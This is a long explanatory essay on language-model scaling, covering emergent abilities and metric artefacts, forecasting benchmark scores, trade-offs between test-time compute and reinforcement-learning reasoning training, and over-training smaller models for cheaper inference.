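In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the ability. They mostly collected published results for model families that came in several sizes. They plotted each family's score on a task against training compute and looked for a flat stretch at chance level followed by a clear rise.

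On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the rise came only at 68 billion parameters. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than the 25% expected from guessing, while the largest versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla did much better.

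| Task | Model | Training compute where the score leaves chance (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 5.0 × 10²³ | 70 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

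The last row is the best example for people who believe in scale. Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla could beat guessing when given one example. OpenAI suspected that GPT-3 struggled because it reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and beat chance, so the problem had been too little scale rather than the architecture.

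The thresholds are coarse, because each model family has only a few sizes, and they differ between families. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA were close to guessing, although it was smaller and had used less compute. Wei and colleagues thought better training data and changes such as splitting numbers into single digits might explain this. Every model they examined stayed at chance on dozens of other tasks.

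### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all L of its tokens are right. If the errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

The errors are not really independent, as the paper admits, but the formula gives curves of the right shape. For an answer of ten tokens it works out like this:

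| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

As accuracy per token rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 11% to 60%. A model that gets half the tokens right would probably score zero on a 100-question test and appear to have no ability. Multiple-choice scoring can also hide progress. The probability a model gives to the right option can rise from 5% to 45% without improving its score, as long as a wrong option has a higher probability.

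Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved steadily instead of jumping. Even the smallest model scored above chance under the strict scoring once they used many more test questions. They also checked a published list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the tasks use those metrics.

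In one experiment, the researchers deliberately produced the appearance of emergence. Small networks got steadily better at classifying handwritten digits as their size increased, but they seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only several correct classifications in a row as a success.

They also warned that some results will look like jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 90,000 combinations (the paper says a million, which seems to be a slip). They said explicitly that they were not ruling out emergent abilities, only claiming that some reported ones are artefacts. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer agreed that bigger models perform better, but saw no evidence that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts.

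### Jumps that survive

But users need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Strict scoring therefore measures what people care about, even if the underlying progress is smooth. It also makes task length important. In the same formula, a model that gets 95% of tokens right completes a 100-token answer 0.6% of the time, and one that gets 99% right completes it 37% of the time. This may partly explain why a small drop in loss can make long tasks feasible.

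This reply gives up the claim that the jump is unpredictable, though. Anyone who had tracked accuracy per token could have seen it coming.

Some jumps also remain under smoother metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct option on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Although this measure is continuous, it stayed at chance level until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

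Du and colleagues also challenged the earlier paper's use of the Brier score. This score adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the truth, so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. A model that is confidently wrong scores worse, so its score can improve just because it becomes less confident, without it learning anything about the subject. They found this kind of improvement before the threshold, where the Brier score improved smoothly but never got better than 0.75, which means a smooth curve is not always evidence of a growing ability.

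After the threshold, however, scores rose gradually, so the ability began at a definite point but developed less abruptly than the word "emergence" suggests.

A theoretical argument also supports the existence of real thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric cannot remove this threshold. But the task is artificial, and it is not yet clear how many useful abilities are like it.

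A flat stretch in average scores can also hide two opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and then improved steadily. These trends cancelled out at first, so the average stayed flat until both groups were improving. A forecaster who looked at the groups separately would have had more information.

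### Predicting ability from loss

Scaling laws already predict loss, so the simplest way to forecast an ability would be to find the loss it requires. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and repeatedly tested them on 12 benchmarks during training. They also did 28 smaller training runs from scratch. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two exam benchmarks and two language versions of a set of math word problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

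This makes loss a better guide than size, but it doesn't solve the forecasting problem. None of the 28 smaller runs got clearly above chance on the four hard benchmarks, so a team with only those runs would have had no trend to extend, and the threshold became visible only after larger models had crossed it. The threshold of 2.2 also doesn't apply to other models, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. For example, 2.2 can't be compared with Chinchilla's loss. Du and colleagues warned that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

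The link between loss and ability also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have similar abilities even when their architectures vary at random, but only if the mix of training text stays the same.

### Predicting ability from other abilities

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) trained no models themselves. They collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, covering areas including knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single underlying factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in those scores, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, the main factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This is decent evidence for general capability, at least among base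 models, where those that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things.

They then used these factors to fit S-curves that predict scores on tasks Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. For most tasks, they fitted the curve on 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The table converts their published errors into the typical gap between predicted and actual scores, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

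| Task | Typical error, predicting from training compute | Typical error, predicting from the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

With this many models, the supposed jumps looked like steep but smooth S-curves. Such a curve can look like a sudden jump when it is drawn from five models spread over several orders of magnitude. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well, and this was a stronger test than fitting old data.

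The method predicts a model's score on a hard task from its scores on easier ones, so it first requires those scores or a good estimate of them. This makes it less useful for predicting what a training run with a new recipe will produce.

Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* covers 36 models of different sizes from 11 architectures, and finds that overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU follow a fairly smooth S-curve as compute grows. But an average over hundreds of tasks can rise smoothly even if scores on many of them jump, so the smooth curve is little evidence of how any particular ability will change.

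### How often do the forecasts fail?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) showed improvement smooth enough to forecast by extending a simple curve. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

This result is quite damaging to the reliability of forecasts. On a question-answering test called CoQA, even the choice of text for measuring loss changed which of two training collections looked better. But the result doesn't show that models fail to improve on 61% of tasks. A sudden take-off is an improvement, and some of the missing trends are due to the experiments themselves. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models only because those models covered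 too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared when the range was wider.

When small models score zero, one remedy is to measure them more finely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model try each problem until it succeeds, so they can measure even a success rate of one in a thousand. This takes a lot of computation when success is rare. Snell and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned models on varying amounts of data from the task, which lets weaker models show some ability. They then fitted a law that included the amount of data and used it to forecast performance on the original test.

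van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier by giving hints. They show the model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each token it writes. Accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint, even for models that score almost nothing without one. The researchers fit a single formula to model scale and hint size together, and then read off its prediction for a larger model with no hint.

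One forecast used runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict how a model from the same family, with a thousand times as much compute, would score on mathematical word problems. It was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary fit to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the ordinary method's worst case, it used two small models and predicted a score close to 100%, when the true score was 12%.

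Chance differences between training runs strongly affect these forecasts. Each run starts from a random seed, which sets things like the network's initial parameters, so two runs with the same recipe can end up with different scores. When van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over several seeds at most of the budgets, their forecasts for this family had a mean error of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used only one seed per budget. Many published scaling curves have a single run at each size, so some of their bumps and jumps may be noise.

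These are good results, but the largest model in that family used 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of the estimate for GPT-4. The method also needs a benchmark with worked solutions, so it can only forecast scores on tests that already exist. GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt surprised people partly because few had thought to test for it.

### Three claims that people run together

"Scaling still works" may mean that loss keeps falling, that scores on known benchmarks keep rising, or that larger models gain new kinds of abilities. Each claim needs its own evidence, but evidence for one is often used to support another.

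To show that loss keeps falling, a developer needs training runs of increasing size and a fixed body of text, which none of the models trained on, to measure loss without a benchmark. The evidence is strong at the sizes researchers have studied publicly, but for the largest models, outsiders depend on what companies choose to release.

Many benchmark scores have risen, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to scale. Measuring this requires models that differ in training compute but share the same data and post-training, and that use the same amount of computation per answer. Commercial models almost never meet these conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can shift scores substantially without more pre-training compute, and that training on the tested tasks can make progress look more predictable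 than it is. A company's new model may therefore score higher for reasons that have little to do with its size.

The claim that larger models gain new kinds of ability is the hardest to establish. Researchers would have to choose the task before seeing the results, test many model sizes with several seeds each, and use a metric that gives credit for partial success. They would also have to show that smaller models still fail with good examples, some fine-tuning or many attempts. Wei and colleagues' survey did not meet this standard, and its largest model, PaLM, was trained with about an eighth of GPT-4's estimated compute. The survey is good evidence that larger models passed tests that smaller ones failed, but weaker evidence that they gained abilities the smaller ones lacked entirely.

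The condition about many attempts matters because a small model might solve a problem only once in a hundred tries. A larger model that solves it every time has then made an existing ability reliable, which is valuable but different from adding a new one. A developer might get some of the same benefit by letting the small model try a hundred times and finding a way to pick out the right answer.

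## How far can more computation on each answer replace a larger model?

Giving a small model a hundred tries at a problem requires no extra training, but it takes a hundred times as much computation per answer. Whether this can replace a larger model depends on how often the small model succeeds and whether there is a way to identify its correct answers. It also depends on how the model was trained. Since 2024, developers have trained models specifically to make good use of long answers.

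### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search

A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes, however difficult that token is to get right. The simplest way to apply more computation to a hard question is therefore to have the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. A thousand tokens of reasoning take about a thousand times the computation of a one-token answer. The model can also use its earlier results in later steps, so it doesn't have to work everything out at once. But an early mistake can spoil everything after it unless the model corrects it.

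A model can also make many separate attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model answers a problem correctly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

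An 81% chance that at least one of the 32 attempts is right helps only if there is a way to identify the right answer. A computer can test a program by running it, and proof-checking software can verify a formal proof. Without such a checker, a developer can hold a vote by taking the most common answer, or ask another model to score the answers and keep the best. A vote would fail in this example because on average only 1.6 of the 32 attempts are right, so any wrong answer that the model gives 10% of the time will usually get more votes. Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, even if the model gives it only 30% of the time.

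In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) warn against applying the formula to a model's average score. Suppose a model averages 5% on a benchmark because it gets half its attempts right on a tenth of the questions and never solves the others. With 32 attempts it solves a tenth of the questions, whereas applying the formula to its average gives 81%.

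When another model judges the answers, extra attempts can make the final answer worse. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a simplified mathematical model in which the judge's standard for a right answer differs from the true one by an adjustable amount. The error kept falling with more attempts when the judge was accurate, but it fell and then rose when the judge was poor, because a larger set of attempts contains more answers that fit the judge's mistaken standard. They found a similar turning point when small language models answered school math problems and other models graded the answers.

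Guided search uses the judge on unfinished solutions. The model writes several possible next steps, the judge scores them, and the model continues from the best one. Suppose a solution has four steps and the model gets each right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds one time in 16, so the model writes about 64 steps for each success. If the judge can spot a bad step immediately, each step takes two tries on average, and the model writes only about eight. This reduction requires a judge that can tell a promising partial solution from a hopeless one.

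Game-playing programs used search long before language models did. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) compares IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which examined more than 100 million positions a second using handwritten rules, with DeepMind's AlphaGo of 2016. AlphaGo examined far fewer positions because one trained network proposed moves and another judged positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, still played much better with search than without it. Search is harder in language because there are far more possible continuations than legal moves in a game, and usually no rule that determines success. According to the paper, early language models were also too weak for repeated attempts to help much, and most users wanted an immediate answer.

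### The exchange rate between training and inference

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites two early estimates, one of them from board games. Both suggest that roughly 1,000 times more inference-time compute is needed to match the gain from 100 times more training compute. At that rate, a developer could match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next without extra training, but only by using about 1,000 times more compute on every answer.

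For language models, an early measurement came from another 2024 paper by Snell and others, which took existing models and showed that a smaller one with more inference-time compute could match or beat a larger one. Roberts and colleagues asked how a developer should train a model in the first place, knowing that it will get many attempts at each question. They set two budgets:

6ND ≤ training compute

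2Nk ≤ inference-time compute per token of the answer

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and k is the number of attempts. Halving the model's size allows twice as many training tokens under the first budget and twice as many attempts under the second. To find the best combination of the three, they extended the Chinchilla formula with a term for attempts, G/k^γ, where G and γ are fitted constants. They also used a second formula that predicts pass@k directly. They fitted both formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under both formulas, the best combination is a much smaller model trained on much more text than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give.

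The team then checked this by over-training 21 models. The table compares the best of them with the best conventionally trained models at the same training compute (2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and the same compute per answer.

| Test | Over-trained model | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
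| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Easy school science | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

In the first row, the small model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and its budget allows 27 attempts, compared with about two for the larger model. Over-trained models performed best on all eight tests. They also performed best on the three tests for which the team fine-tuned the models, although the best size then rose slightly. This fits earlier findings that over-trained models are harder to fine-tune.

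These scores are pass@k, so they assume a perfect checker that uses no compute. If a model makes 27 guesses at a missing word and one is right, it gets full credit, but a user would not know which guess to believe. The models are also tiny, and both kinds fail almost completely on school science questions. The experiment is good evidence that a developer who has a checker and plans many attempts should train a smaller model for longer. It does not show how much extra computation on each answer would make up for a smaller model at GPT-4's scale on a hard problem.

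### Where more attempts stop helping

If a model has a small probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. That is 14 attempts when the model is right 5% of the time, about 7,000 when it is right once in 10,000 tries, and about 700,000 when it is right once in a million. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. In Halder and Pehlevan's mathematical model, the advantage of extra inference-time compute over more training data also shrinks as the task gets harder.

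Many useful tasks, such as writing an essay or a business plan, have no test that can check the result, and voting on the most common answer doesn't work when no two attempts are alike. A model then has to judge the attempts, and generating more of them may mainly produce answers that the judge wrongly rates highly.

Extra computation also can't make up for facts that a model never learned. A model can work out the product of two numbers but not the date of an obscure treaty, so extra attempts only produce more guesses. A search engine might supply the date, but the gain then comes from the search engine. A model that learned more facts in training therefore keeps an advantage on such questions.

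### Training a model to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained specifically for long reasoning. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on written reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. In the usual form of this reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better solutions more likely.

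A common method compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then favours whatever the right solutions had in common, which may include checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

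This training took little compute at first compared with pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI then used more than ten times as much compute for this training on o3 as on o1.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, tries to express the gain as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. The researchers fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against training compute for a family of models, then estimated how much pre-training compute a non-reasoning model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on a set of difficult science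 questions, although o1 probably took less than 20% more compute to train. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10, which is half of a GPT step on a logarithmic scale.

Epoch's researchers point out several weaknesses in their method. They had few data points, and some models may have seen the test questions in training. They had to guess which model each reasoning model was built from. Their estimate also combines the effects of training and longer answers, since Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times more tokens with extended thinking switched on. They ignored other improvements in methods over the same period, which may have made the gain look smaller than it was.

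The benefit was fairly broad. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement with reasoning models. Weak spots included writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken. But most benchmarks use questions whose answers are easy to check, which suit reasoning training, so the sample probably overstates how much that training helps with other tasks.

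### Does reasoning training add abilities?

Reasoning training, too, may add abilities or may only make existing ones reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, both before and after the training. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart did.

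An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on the first attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

Lucky guesses could explain the result in mathematics, where a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues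 concluded that the current methods do not produce new reasoning, although distillation from a stronger model can.

Later work makes that conclusion look too general. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models, with 14 and 12 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, like Yue and colleagues, they found better first attempts but fewer problems solved overall. But on a planning task called BoxNet, the larger model's success on the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, adding some programming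 to the training data changed whether the range of solved problems grew or shrank.

Cheng and colleagues also had a language model sort solutions by their basic strategy. After training, the average number of strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Even so, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster search.

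That 12.7% is weaker evidence of new abilities than it may seem. If the base model uses a strategy 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that none of 16 answers will use it. In their own theory, Cheng and colleagues explain the wider range of solved problems as a shift towards strategies that the base model already used, but rarely.

I think the dispute is partly about what counts as new. Suppose a task has 20 successive steps and reasoning training raises the chance of getting each one right from 60% to 80%. The chance of completing the task rises from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 87. The base model could already do each step some of the time, so in one sense training added nothing, but for a user with a good checker, a practically impossible task has become possible. The mathematics problems in these experiments are fairly short, so the results may miss most of this effect. The evidence so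 far suggests that reasoning training mostly strengthens what the base model can already do, but we don't yet know how far longer training on more varied tasks could go beyond that.

### A ceiling on reasoning training

Scaling laws for pre-training have no visible ceiling on the reducible loss they remove. Khatri and colleagues found a different shape for reasoning training, after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For a fixed model and set of problems, the share of test problems solved, R, follows an S-curve:

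R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness. In one set of comparisons, the best recipe had a steepness of about 2. At that value, a run achieves 10% of its total gain at a third of M and 90% at three times M, so 80% of the gain comes within a ninefold increase in compute.

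The team fitted one of these curves to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the second half. Some choices of method changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling itself. In one comparison, doing the last stage of the network's arithmetic at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling.

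Khatri and colleagues applied the same recipe to a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters. It had a much higher performance ceiling than the smaller model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two models also differ in design, so size may not fully explain the improvement.

Most of these measurements use held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. They show that developers can predict progress on a familiar kind of mathematics problem, which is much narrower than predicting progress in general capability. Cheng and colleagues found that similar curves predicted later progress well for some mixtures of training data and kinds of test but not others.

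### Ord's case that the gains come from longer answers

If reasoning training mainly makes long answers useful, its benefits require extra computation on every use. In his October 2025 essay *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the direct effect of training from the effect of longer answers. Epoch AI had compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking turned off, to its predecessor and attributed about half of the new model's gain to training. But even with extended thinking off, the new model wrote at least twice as many tokens as the old one. Ord drew a trend line through the new model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the old model fell below the line at its own length. He counted only that gap as the direct effect of training.

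| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Harder competition mathematics (Mock AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the old model's, so they cost about 30 times as much. The calculation uses only one pair of models and assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was developed from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its percentages are also less meaningful than they look, because most of the gain needed both training and longer answers. As Ord says, training taught the model to use long answers productively.

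Ord then compared reinforcement learning with longer answers as ways to spend more compute. OpenAI had published two graphs of o1's scores on a mathematics competition. With 100 times more inference-time compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. The gain from reinforcement learning is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times more compute. A later OpenAI graph that included o3 fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

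He combined this with the two early exchange rates. If 100 times more training compute is worth 1,000 times more inference-time compute, it is worth about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. Poor returns were acceptable while developers were spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase at that stage raises the total cost of training only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. But xAI's chart suggested that it had spent as much on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as on pre-training. From there, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and later ones by nearly ten.

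In the first version of his argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase. A month later he allowed for "another jump or two" from a further 10- or 100-fold increase. He thought longer answers would then be the main remaining way to turn compute into better results, and that they give a model more time without making it more intelligent.

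### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that when a model can already solve a task with more inference-time compute, using that compute is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that long answers will remain expensive.

The figure of 10,000 comes from the slopes of a few points on graphs that OpenAI released without full details. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a common older one, though with much less compute than o1 or o3 used. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of its costs. These are strong reasons not to treat 10,000 as a constant. But performance in the same experiments has a ceiling, so a developer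 with a more efficient recipe may also run out of gains sooner unless it improves the model or the problems.

Ord's figure of 100 times more inference-time compute in place of 10,000 times more reinforcement learning applies, at best, to problems already partly within a model's reach. Epoch AI points out that more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that no amount of inference-time compute had allowed before, including many in METR's suite. A developer therefore can't always skip most of the training and let the model write for longer instead.

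Epoch AI compares the cost of using two models that each solved about 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 generated about 5 million in December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold per year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5 to 10 times a year because of smaller models, shorter reasoning and better chips. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

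Falling costs answer Ord's worry about any given task more fully than his worry about progress. The newest abilities keep requiring long answers from the newest model, so people at the frontier who want them pay a high price each time. Epoch AI also concedes that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle, and that the measured savings may partly reflect how well such models do on benchmarks.

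Ord's view starts from the claim that pre-training "stalled", by which he means that developers now increase pre-training compute by a factor of less than 3 each year, down from more than 10, and that each tenfold increase brings less practical benefit. He has since said that scaling laws may well still hold, without even a kink in the curve. He gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia plus an endless supply of nursery rhymes, whose loss would keep falling without the model becoming much more useful. Companies have already used most of the best text, so he thinks more pre-training increasingly resembles adding rhymes. However, developers can choose what text to add, and many now generate text for training.

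### Why a stronger base model may still be needed

Reinforcement learning from right and wrong answers works only if the model sometimes answers correctly. If a base model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 56% of the time. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, only 1.6% of groups contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. A stronger base model therefore learns more from the same hard problems. Developers can help a weaker model with simpler problems, hints or partial rewards, but those take work to prepare. A base model may also be stronger because of more or better pre-training data rather than size. For GPT-5, OpenAI chose to put more post-training into a smaller model.

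When successes are rare, the number of attempts needed is inversely proportional to the success rate, and the cost of each attempt is proportional to the number of active parameters. So if answers are equally long and a perfect checker exists, a model with ten times the active parameters is cheaper only if it succeeds more than ten times as often. That is impossible on a problem the smaller model solves half the time. But if the smaller model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and the larger model solves it once in 100, using the larger model costs a tenth as much. The larger model has the advantage more often on long tasks, because small improvements at each step multiply. It has a further advantage when there is no good checker, because a user who can't tell which of many answers is right needs a model that is usually right the first time.

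## How do smaller models catch up with larger ones, and what do they still lack?

A larger model may be right more often, but it uses more compute for every token it generates, and a popular model generates trillions. Developers therefore try to match a large model's performance with a small one, and they have had a lot of success. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best models anyone can download and run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

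### Over-training and the lifetime cost of a model

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, and each token the model handles afterwards takes about 2N. If it handles T tokens for its users, its lifetime compute is about

6ND + 2NT

Once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on, serving it has taken as much compute as training it. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that point comes at 45 trillion. Models that reason at length reach it sooner.

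Both terms grow with N, so a developer who expects heavy use should over-train, which means training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal. The table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula to estimate how much text a smaller model would need to match Chinchilla's loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Lifetime FLOP, 10 trillion tokens served | Lifetime FLOP, 100 trillion tokens served |
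|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.59 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 14.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 0.76 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |

A model half the size of Chinchilla needs 2.6 times as much text to match its loss, but only 30% more training compute, and serving the smaller model saves that much compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Halving the size again takes another eight times as much text, and serving makes up for the extra training compute only after about 66 trillion tokens. Below roughly 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the loss from the network's small size alone exceeds Chinchilla's whole reducible loss. The exact numbers depend on uncertain constants, but the extra compute needed for over-training is clearly small at first and then rises steeply.

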